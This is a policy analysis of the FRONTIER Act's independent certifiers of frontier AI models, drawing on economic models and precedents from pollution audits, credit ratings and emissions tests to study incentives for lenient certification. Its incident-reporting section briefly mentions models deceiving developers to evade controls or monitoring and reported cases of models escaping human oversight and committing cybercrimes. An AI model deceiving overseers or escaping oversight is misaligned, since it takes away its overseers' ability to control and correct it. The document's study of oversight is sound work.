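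A plan is also approved before the IVO has examined the model. Under the plan, the IVO might ask novices to design a biological experiment, some with the model's help and some with only a search engine. Suppose experts score the designs made with the model 15% higher, but the novices who used it do no better in a laboratory. The plan probably won't specify whether that result is acceptable, so somebody at the IVO will have to decide.

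The bill requires a developer's safety framework to identify the risk thresholds the developer uses, and the IVO then judges whether the framework is adequate. An IVO that starts from the developer's thresholds will probably end up closer to them than one that has to come up with its own first.

King also wants Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that develops tests for advanced AI, so that it can supply methods for everyone to use. This would help because, if two IVOs got the same results from the same tests but reached different verdicts, the overseer would know that they disagreed about how to interpret the results or how much risk to accept.

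### The democratic objection

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. They asked Congress to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits, so they object to companies writing their own rules, not to outside checks. But much of their objection also applies to an IVO that decides what risk of a pandemic is worth taking, because voters did not choose its directors and cannot remove them.

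One good reply is that the developer makes this decision now, and voters didn't choose its directors either. An IVO with no stake in the product would be an improvement. Experts in government also routinely make such judgements, such as which side effects are acceptable in a medicine. However, those officials answer to politicians whom voters can remove, and people can often challenge their decisions in court. The reply is therefore much stronger if the Under Secretary sets the acceptable level of risk by a public rule. Without that rule, the IVO is still more independent than the developer but hardly more accountable to the public.

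Congress could also keep the decision within government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would require models to meet safety standards set by the government and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Officials would then be responsible for choosing the level of risk. That seems right, but they would be just as unsure as an IVO about the probability of a pandemic.

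### How long a clean record takes

A government could judge a private regulator of banks by counting frauds, but counting catastrophes takes far too long.

A developer-year is one developer operating for one year. Suppose that disasters happen independently, at an average rate of r per developer-year. The chance of seeing none in n developer-years is then e^(−rn). This chance is very small when r is high and n is large, so a long clean record is evidence that r is low. Analysts usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on r, which is ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

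| Time without a disaster, with five developers | Developer-years | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 30% |
| 10 years | 50 | 6% |
| 60 years | 300 | 1% |
| 600 years | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% rate would not be very safe, since five developers would cause a disaster about once every 20 years. The 60-year figure is also optimistic. It assumes a constant rate, but developers replace their models every few months, and one model's safe record is weak evidence of how safe a much more capable successor will be. Five developers also provide less evidence than five independent trials would, because an attack that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's.

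Aircraft manufacturers have a similar problem, since they would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to confirm their figure by observation. They instead estimate the risk largely from the failure rates of components, many of which they can test thousands of times, but a frontier model has no comparable set of parts.

Any rule that revokes a licence after a bad outcome is a weak safeguard when disasters are rare, because a lax certifier can keep a clean record for years. Suppose a careful certifier and a lax one have two clients each. Each client has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster if its certifier is careful, and a 1% chance if its certifier is lax. After ten years, the careful certifier has a 98% chance of a clean record, and the lax one still has an 82% chance. An overseer who initially thought a certifier equally likely to be careful or lax should,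 after a clean decade, raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to only about 55%. A disaster should lower that probability to about 10%, but this much stronger evidence arrives only after people have been harmed.

The threat of revocation is also a weak deterrent here, because the lax certifier saves money on testing every year and has only about a 2% chance each year of losing its licence over a disaster.

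The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it has verified fail to reach acceptable levels of mitigation, even if no disaster has occurred. But without a disaster, the Under Secretary would have to show that a model's risks exceeded its benefits, which is the judgement the IVO was licensed to make. The Under Secretary would therefore have to judge IVOs mainly by their methods.

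### Near misses as earlier evidence

Supporters of outcome standards can reply that an overseer can judge certifiers by less serious incidents, which happen more often than disasters. Suppose near misses are 100 times as common as disasters. Each of the lax certifier's clients would then have one near miss a year on average, and each of the careful certifier's clients would have one a decade. If a certifier's clients go two years without a near miss, the overseer's probability that the certifier is careful should rise from 50% to 97%.

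The figure of 100 is only an assumption, though. Aviation regulators can estimate the ratio between lesser incidents and accidents from decades of both. Nobody knows the ratio for frontier AI, and it may be very different for an escaped model than for a biological attack.

The FRONTIER Act would at least produce some data. A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Three of the four kinds of incident require no injury or damage:

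- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them.
- The developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The remaining kind is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. There may be plenty to report, since ARI and its co-signatories refer to recent cases of models escaping human oversight and committing cybersecurity crimes.

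But the list has a serious gap. If a model helped someone make a toxin, and the police arrested that person before anyone was hurt, the developer might have nothing to report, because the weights would be safe, the model would have done what its user asked, and there would have been no harm. So the reply is reasonably good for loss of control but poor for biological misuse.

A low count is also hard to interpret, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks. If the overseer revoked licences because clients reported too many incidents, IVOs would have a reason to prefer clients that don't look. Treating an incident as a reason for a back-check would be better. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, and that assessment could cover whether the IVO missed something it should have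 found.

### What the US Constitution allows

If Congress let certifiers decide how much risk is acceptable, the courts might object. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the courts' nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can pass it on. When Congress gives power to a government agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. Courts have accepted very broad principles, and would probably accept the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks. They are stricter when Congress gives power to a private body.

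In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for other producers by agreement with representatives of most miners. The Court objected that a company might have to obey private competitors with opposing interests. Congress then passed a law under which boards of producers proposed minimum coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission, not the producers, set the prices.

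The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications carriers to subsidise services for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. A private company, owned by an association of carriers, projects the costs and revenues that determine the charge. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections. The FCC publishes the charge, which takes effect unless the FCC changes it within 14 days.

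The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* summarises the company's role as "non-binding advice". The majority also rejected the theory that a broad delegation to an agency and the agency's reliance on a private company can be unlawful together even if each is lawful alone. This helps the FRONTIER Act, which combines a vague standard with private examiners.

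The closest cases to a certifier with real power come from horse racing. In 2020 Congress put a private authority in charge of rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress promptly gave the FTC that power, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.

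The next dispute was about enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the authority could not investigate and punish people because the FTC could step in only afterwards, while the Eighth Circuit found the FTC's powers sufficient. Three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court set aside both decisions and told the two courts to reconsider them in light of that case. *Consumers' Research* does not directly settle whether review after a penalty is enough, because the private company in that case had no power to punish anyone.

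Under this test, a private body may do the work and recommend a result, but it must be subordinate to a government agency that can review its decisions and has the final say. An IVO that only reports should pass. The FCC appoints its private company's board and approves its budget. The Under Secretary would do neither for an IVO, but the IVO would also decide less than that company does. Congress would impose the developer's duties to hire the IVO and answer its reports. The Secretary of Commerce, not the IVO, would issue any emergency order, and the developer could challenge it in court.

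The position would change if the Under Secretary wrote a rule requiring developers to make every correction their IVO recommended. The IVO's opinion would then bind the developer, and the bill has no procedure for asking the Under Secretary to overturn it. The power to revoke the IVO's licence might not be enough, since a court could reasonably see revocation as punishing the IVO rather than reviewing the correction.

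Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would face a similar challenge in the United States if they could fine developers without agency review. FINRA has faced one even though the SEC has long supervised it. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

Ball's scheme is voluntary for developers, but someone harmed by the misuse of a certified model could lose the right to sue because of a private body's decision, without ever having agreed to take part. If Congress adopted the scheme, it would be safer to let the commission reverse an individual certificate as well as revoke the certifier's licence.

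The safest design for binding corrections would let the developer appeal to the Under Secretary before a correction took effect. But if the appeal took three months, the developer could keep using the model unchanged during that time, unless the Secretary found the danger imminent and issued an emergency order.

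## What happens when the developer chooses and pays its certifier?

Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, each very large developer would hire its own IVO. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that this gives the IVO a financial reason to be lenient with its client, and makes the same objection to California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot. The arrangement does create that incentive, but its strength depends on what the IVO would lose by being strict and what it would lose if the overseer caught it being lenient.

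### When leniency pays

Suppose an IVO finds a serious weakness in a client's safeguards and could leave it out of the report. If the IVO cares only about money, leniency pays when:

(added chance of losing the client through strictness) × (value of the client) > (chance of detection) × (value of the licence)

"Value" here means future profit. The licence is worth the future profit from all of the IVO's clients, because the IVO can't serve any of them without it.

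Suppose the client is worth $100 million to the IVO, and a strict report makes the IVO 30 percentage points more likely to lose it. A strict report then costs the IVO $30 million on average. If the IVO has three such clients, its licence is worth $300 million, and the chance of detection must exceed 10% for honesty to be more profitable. If this is its only client, the licence is worth $100 million and the chance must exceed 30%.

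These thresholds are probably too low because they assume that an overseer who detects leniency always revokes the licence. If the overseer revoked it only half the time, the thresholds would double to 20% and 60%. They also exclude any savings from doing less testing. An IVO with three clients that skipped $15 million of testing would gain $45 million from leniency, so its threshold would be 15% even if detection always led to revocation. Disasters alone are unlikely to trigger revocation that often, since in the earlier example a lax certifier had only about a 2% chance each year of losing its licence because of a disaster.

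### Strausz's model of an honest certifier

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks when a certifier's reputation is valuable enough to keep it honest. (By "capture" he means taking bribes, which is closer to what this report calls corruption.)

In his model, a new producer arrives in each period with one product, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers would pay a price equal to the quality if they knew it, but only the producer does. A certifier can measure the quality at a cost c and publish it for a fee p. Producers buy a certificate if their product's quality is at least 2p. The other products sell for their average quality, which is p. The certifier's expected profit from honest work is therefore (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period.

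The certifier could instead offer to certify any product as perfect in return for a bribe. A producer whose product would otherwise sell for p will pay up to 1 − p for this. The bribe is worth λ(1 − p) to the certifier, where λ is at most 1, and lower if the producer has to pay in some roundabout way, such as a side contract. Buyers discover the true quality once they use the product, and never trust a lying certifier again. If the certifier values a dollar in the next period at δ dollars today, honesty pays when:

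λ(1 − p) ≤ δ(1 − 2p)(p − c) / (1 − δ)

The left side is the bribe, and the right side is the present value of the future profits the certifier would lose. This is the same kind of comparison as in the leniency calculation, except that here detection is certain and buyers impose the punishment.

With c = 0 and λ = 1, an honest monopolist's most profitable fee is 0.25. At that fee, the certifier earns 0.125 per period from honest work and the bribe is 0.75, so it stays honest only if δ is at least 0.86. At a fee of 0.1, δ must be at least 0.92. A certifier with lower fees is harder to trust because it has less future income to lose and can charge more for a false certificate. Strausz finds that the fee may therefore have to exceed even the monopoly fee.

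As in the leniency calculation, a certifier with fewer clients has less to lose by lying. If a second certifier takes half of the market at a fee of 0.25, the required δ rises from 0.86 to 0.92, because each certifier has half as much future income to lose while the bribe stays the same size. Strausz uses the same reasoning to explain why outside certifiers exist. A certifier that lies for one client risks the income from all of them, whereas a producer vouching for itself risks only its own.

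The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that buyers learn the truth. A hospital can use an AI system for years without finding out whether it would help a terrorist. If the truth came out only one time in ten, the required δ at a fee of 0.25 would be about 0.98, so the certifier would have to care about the future almost as much as the present.

Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, suggest making certificates less precise, which limits the bribes a certifier can collect. Less precise certificates might suit a consumer label, but an overseer deciding whether to restrict a model needs the details they leave out.

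Strausz notes that documented cases of certifiers selling false findings are fairly rare. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone usually has to repeat a certifier's work to document that a finding was false.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, a state regulator in India, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

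Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the board.

Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, despite strict rules. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost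 about 40,000. Strausz's model would predict dishonest auditing in such a market, since an auditor that can't make a profit from honest work has little to lose by lying.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for an audit by a private firm. A random 240 of them kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
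- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

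Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. A reading in that range lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. The difference from the back-checks suggests that auditors were making numbers up, because if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

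Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some cheating continued, since 39% of the new auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants assigned to them by lottery than at plants that had hired them. This is strong evidence that the rules about hiring, pay and checking caused much of the false reporting, and that removing a few dishonest firms would not have fixed it.

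The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% fall. Nearly all the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

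Those plants had the most to fear from the board, which warned of closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when it found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Duflo and colleagues therefore expect honest audits to reduce pollution only where the regulator is known to punish it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may face no penalty for ignoring an IVO's recommendations unless the risk is imminent. Better incentives for IVOs could therefore produce accurate reports without making the models any safer.

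### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the lottery, the pool and the back-checks as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately.

The timing of the accuracy bonus suggests that it had an effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, interrupting a steady decline. The researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else might have changed at the same time, but it is hard to think what. They also found tentative evidence that back-checks helped, since audit firms that had recently experienced one became more accurate at plants still under the old system.

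In theory, each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Auditors assigned by lottery but paid less than measuring costs would still have a reason to invent numbers. An overseer that copies only one part should therefore not expect anything like an 80% improvement.

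The old system was also unusually bad. An IVO that earned millions from each client would probably run most of its tests, so there would be fewer false findings to eliminate. A pollution reading is much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether safeguards are adequate, so back-checks might catch an IVO that invents test results but miss one that interprets real results too leniently.

### Did the reform last?

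Gujarat kept the random assignment of auditors but not the field checks. The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, and the court, which had created the audit scheme, approved them in 2015. Software has assigned auditors at random since then, according to J-PAL, and plants pay a fixed fee. The board was still assigning auditors this way in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the board had not started using outside experts to recheck readings on site. Instead, its own officials scrutinised the reports. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but adopted neither random assignment nor fixed fees.

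India's state auditor later examined the reports on 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG of India's *Other important issues* describes readings that didn't match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors, which is the kind of mismatch back-checks are meant to catch. Only six of the 26 reports gave the total amount of air pollution, and five of those totals were wrong. This doesn't prove that auditors returned to their old habits, because nobody compared the reports with those from before the reform.

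The lottery probably survived because software can run it cheaply. Back-checks need people in the field every year, and the state abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018. A new AI overseer with no dedicated budget would face similar pressure.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules in August 2025. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random, but another clause lets companies assign audits themselves, and it is not clear how the two fit together. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts of interest that arise from how auditors are paid.

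### What the AI safeguards leave in place

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the arrangements that the experiment changed as they were in Gujarat's old system.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat experiment | IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Yearly auditor under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Plant | Lottery | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Plant | Central pool | Developer | Developer |
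| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed, above the cost of the work | Not set by the bill | Not set by the bill; may not depend on the result |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | 20% of readings | The Under Secretary may order them | None required |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus in the second year | None in the bill | None in the bill |

The ban on tying the yearly auditor's fee to the result is sensible and stops the crudest deals. But an IVO paid a flat fee for two years still knows that the developer can hire someone else in the third, so it has the same incentive to be lenient. The bill should also distinguish fees tied to the result from Gujarat's bonus, which depended on whether a reading was accurate, not on whether it pleased the plant.

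The ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but a firm that expects $100 million in profit from a client has a large stake in pleasing it even without shares. Disclosing an IVO's funding may help the overseer decide whose work to back-check, but it doesn't by itself reduce what the IVO stands to lose by being strict.

A scheme closer to the experiment would have the very large developers pay into a fund. The overseer would hold a lottery among licensed IVOs with the right skills, and the fund would pay the winner a fixed fee for, say, three years. The IVO's strictness would then have almost no effect on whether it kept its client, so it would gain little from being lenient even if it were unlikely to be caught. A flat fee would still reward an IVO for doing less work, so the scheme would also need back-checks.

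Congress would probably have to amend the bill to allow this. The registration fee can't fund assessments, and under the bill developers must "retain" an IVO, which suggests that they choose it. The Under Secretary might partly achieve this with conflict-of-interest rules, for example by setting a minimum contract length.

Certifiers paid from a public fund may try to please whoever runs it. Debadityo Sinha of the Indian legal think tank Vidhi warned Mongabay-India that a certifying agency without independence could give in to "industry or government pressures". A government that wanted its country's leading developer to release a model quickly could pressure an IVO through its funding. Fixed fees and a lottery that outsiders can inspect would make this harder, since officials could not easily reward a helpful IVO with more work.

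### Consulting work, donors and job offers

A lottery for assessments wouldn't stop a developer from paying an IVO for something else. According to Strausz, the accounting firm Andersen allegedly received lucrative side deals in return for its favourable audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricts what other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

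Strausz thinks that restricting auditors' consulting work could make them less honest. An auditor caught lying loses its consulting profits, so an auditor without those profits has less to lose by lying.

Whether he is right depends on whether the certifier would lose that work. Suppose an IVO has three clients, each worth $100 million for assessments and $50 million for consulting. A strict report that adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing a client altogether now has an expected cost of $45 million. If the IVO would lose all its consulting along with its licence, it has $450 million at stake, and the detection threshold stays at 10%. If it could keep consulting without a licence, only $300 million is at stake, and the threshold rises to 15%. The second case seems more likely for AI, because a developer might happily buy advice from a firm that had assessed it too leniently. An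 IVO that advised on safeguards would also be assessing its own work. So a ban on consulting for assessment clients looks right, as long as assessment fees are high enough to make the licence valuable.

The promise of future work is harder to ban. A developer can mention that it will need a lot of biological testing next year without offering anything improper. An IVO has only a handful of possible clients, so it can't easily risk offending one, and the others may hear how strict it was.

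Nonprofit certifiers can avoid client fees but still have donors. Suppose a foundation holds much of its wealth in one developer's shares and also funds the nonprofit that assesses that developer. No money passes from the developer to the nonprofit, so a rule about direct financial interests might not cover this connection. The nonprofit's staff might still worry that a harsh assessment would put their grant at risk. Such a donor could also make a certifier too harsh on the developer's rivals. The overseer would need to know who an IVO's main donors are and what they own.

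A certifier's employees also have incentives of their own. An evaluator who earns $300,000 a year may hope for a $1 million job at the developer. If she thinks a harsh report would cut her chance from 30% to 20%, writing it would cost her $70,000 a year in expected pay. The threat to her employer's licence may not worry her much, because she can work elsewhere if the certifier closes.

India's new rules cover personal ties fairly broadly. They bar an auditor who has a spouse, sibling, parent or child at the company, or who has a reasonable expectation of financial gain from it, which might include a job under discussion. The FRONTIER Act bans financial interests only for yearly auditors and doesn't define the term. A cooling-off period before assessors could join a developer they had assessed would help, but few people can do this work, and some of them would refuse a job at an IVO if it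 closed off better-paid ones. A one-year period would probably be tolerable, but five years would probably be too long.

### The case for letting developers choose

Letting developers choose their certifiers has advantages. A developer can hire a certifier quickly, without waiting for an official to run a lottery or approve a contract. It can also look for the right expertise, since a team skilled at testing for cyberattacks may know little about biological viruses. And it may share sensitive material more willingly with people it trusts.

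Financial auditing is the main precedent. Companies generally choose and pay their auditors, and Congress left this in place even after Enron. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Instead, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, and investigates and fines auditors. The Act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. An AI developer could have independent directors choose its certifier too, but they would still answer to shareholders and not to the people a catastrophe would harm.

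Duflo and colleagues accept part of this case. An auditor needs time to learn a complicated client's books, so they suggest that assignments in such settings might last longer than a year. They also think auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, even when clients hire them, because reputation matters more there. But they add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without oversight.

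Speed and expertise seem to me weaker arguments against a lottery than they first appear. An overseer could assign an IVO for several years, long before any particular release, so the lottery need not delay a model. An IVO without biologists could subcontract the biology work.

Trust is a better argument for letting developers choose, since a developer can make an assessor's work difficult if it dislikes the assessor. As a compromise, each developer could reject one name from a list of qualified IVOs before the lottery. With only three IVOs on the list, though, developers might all reject the strictest one, and it would never get a client.

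## Does competition between certifiers raise standards or lower them?

Supporters of private certifiers expect competition to produce better tests. When sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, Fathom praised it for creating a "competitive market of independent verifiers", in which rivals would keep improving their methods and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed. Ball hopes competition will also stop certifiers from adding needless requirements, and that some will specialise, for instance in models that anyone can download and alter. Hadfield and Clark expect certifiers to police each other, since one that loses a client to a cheating rival has a reason to expose that rival.

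These benefits are plausible, but certifiers compete to give developers, their customers, what they want. A developer may want an accurate assessment, particularly if its own customers insist on one, or it may just want a favourable one. Competition should therefore raise standards only if developers gain from accuracy or the overseer holds every certifier to a minimum standard.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the overseer to enforce that minimum. They also want governments to make it easy to switch certifiers, so that certifiers have to keep competing for clients. But easy switching also helps developers leave certifiers they find too strict.

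### How issuers shopped for credit ratings

Certifier shopping is a client's search for the certifier most likely to give a favourable finding, and the best-known case comes from finance. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is usually the top grade. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have generally paid for their own ratings. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, produce most ratings.

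Before 2008, a bank that wanted to sell securities backed by mortgages could show the deal to several credit rating agencies and ask each for a provisional view. It then hired the agencies whose answers it liked. An agency it turned away earned little or nothing, and investors often never learned that the agency had looked at the deal. The US commission that investigated the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. This shopping for ratings was only one cause, since the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

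Ratings shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest, because investors see only the ratings the issuer chooses to publish. Suppose each agency has a 20% chance of mistaking a bad security for a good one, and the agencies make their mistakes independently. An issuer with a bad security then has a 20% chance of getting a good rating if it can ask only one agency, 36% if it can ask two and publish the better rating, and 49% if it can ask three.

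Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add dishonest agencies to this picture. In their model, an agency receives an imperfect private signal about an investment, sets a fee and shows the issuer the rating it would publish. The issuer pays only if it wants to use the rating. An agency that calls a bad investment good collects the fee, but it risks losing future profits if the investment fails and investors work out that the agency misreported it. Some investors understand this incentive, while others take ratings at face value.

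The agency inflates its rating when the fee exceeds the future profits it risks losing by doing so. This is similar to the earlier calculation of when leniency is profitable for an IVO. Inflation is more likely when many investors take ratings at face value, because a good rating then earns the issuer more. It is also more likely in a boom, when fewer investments fail and expose inflated ratings.

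Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one, even if they are no less honest, because the issuer can buy only the favourable rating when they disagree. A second rating would help investors if they saw both, so the harm comes from letting the issuer hide one.

Bolton and colleagues propose making issuers pay before they see the rating and requiring agencies to disclose every rating they produce. They argue that this would substantially reduce the conflicts of interest. In June 2008, New York's attorney general persuaded the three big agencies to accept part of this idea and charge for reviewing mortgage deals whether or not the issuer hired them. By then, banks were selling very few mortgage securities, so the agreement was a poor test of the idea.

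The FRONTIER Act would stop a developer from hiding a bad report and commissioning another, because the Under Secretary gets an IVO's report as soon as the developer does. But the developer could still shop for a lenient IVO by asking several, before signing a contract, how they would treat a particular test result and hiring the one with the most convenient answer. It could also change IVOs after a harsh report. Both would be much easier to spot if IVOs had to tell the Under Secretary about every approach from a developer and any opinion they gave in reply.

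### A third rating agency and a board that never met

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated American corporate ratings until Fitch became a serious competitor around the turn of the century. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch gained more market share with those where it gained less. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less correlated with the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting which companies would default. The loss of accuracy is more worrying than the higher ratings, which alone could mean that the companies had become safer.

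But Fitch didn't enter industries at random, and it may have grown fastest where ratings were about to rise anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question in 2015 and found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. So the episode is a reason to doubt that a third agency improves ratings, but not strong evidence that it makes them worse.

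Congress came close to ending issuers' choice of rating agency for structured securities, which had done the most damage. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64–35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to the bill that became the Dodd–Frank Act. Under the amendment, a public board overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to give each new structured security its first rating. Issuers could still have bought more ratings, but they could not have avoided the assigned agency if they expected it to be strict.

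In the final law, House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a requirement that the SEC study the idea and then create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate, with Franken's version as the default. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but never set up the board. Its 2014 rules left issuers free to choose their rating agency and were meant to keep the agencies' sales staff from influencing analysts.

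Critics of the board reasonably objected that investors might treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement, and that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. A board that rewarded accuracy would also have needed years of default data to measure it. Gujarat's lottery for pollution auditors shows that assignment is feasible, but an established industry has a lot to lose from it. Congress would probably find it easier to assign IVOs from the start than to take the choice away from developers later.

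### Car inspections in New York

The most detailed evidence on competition between inspectors comes from car emissions testing. New York State licenses private garages to test emissions and fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study. Garages therefore could not compete on price, but they could attract drivers by making the test easier to pass. A driver who passes may also come back for repairs, which are worth far more to the garage than the test.

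Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles of each one, about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. They compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year.

Each extra competitor raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so an extra competitor meant that roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first competitor had the largest effect, about three times the average, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth.

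Garages in crowded areas might simply see better-kept cars, but three other results make this an unlikely explanation:

- Competition had no such effect at the 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities. They had no outside customers to lose.
- The effect was about 0.25 percentage points for cars from model years 1996 to 2000, and close to zero for newer ones. The rules for the older cars made it easier to pass a faulty car by clearing the fault codes from its computer.
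- Competition had almost no effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Facilities risked losing business when they failed a car, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. In 2010 the state audited every facility at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This enforcement may have limited the cheating, but it evidently didn't stop it.

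New facilities responded to each competitor about four times as strongly as established ones. With no competitors nearby, new facilities were stricter than established ones. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a new business that has few customers and cannot offer a low introductory price has to find another way to attract customers. These findings are relevant to IVOs because every IVO would be a new business.

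IVOs could compete on price, which New York's garages couldn't. This might reduce the pressure to be lenient, but probably not by much. Suppose one IVO charges $10 million less than another, but is more likely to recommend changes that delay a model earning $500 million a month. The cheaper IVO costs the developer more if it adds one day to the expected delay, since the model earns about $16 million a day.

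### Where rival laboratories work well

Competition seems to have worked better among the laboratories that test equipment for American workplaces. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use certified products in many categories, including most electrical equipment. Its rules once named only two testers, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. After a smaller competitor sued, OSHA opened the market in 1988, and it now recognises about 20 laboratories.

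A heater manufacturer chooses and pays its laboratory, just as a developer would choose and pay its IVO. But OSHA recognises each laboratory for particular test standards, which specify what to measure and what counts as a pass. Two laboratories that test the same heater should get the same result, so they compete mainly on price, speed and service. OSHA audits the laboratories, which must be independent of manufacturers and must inspect factories after certifying a product.

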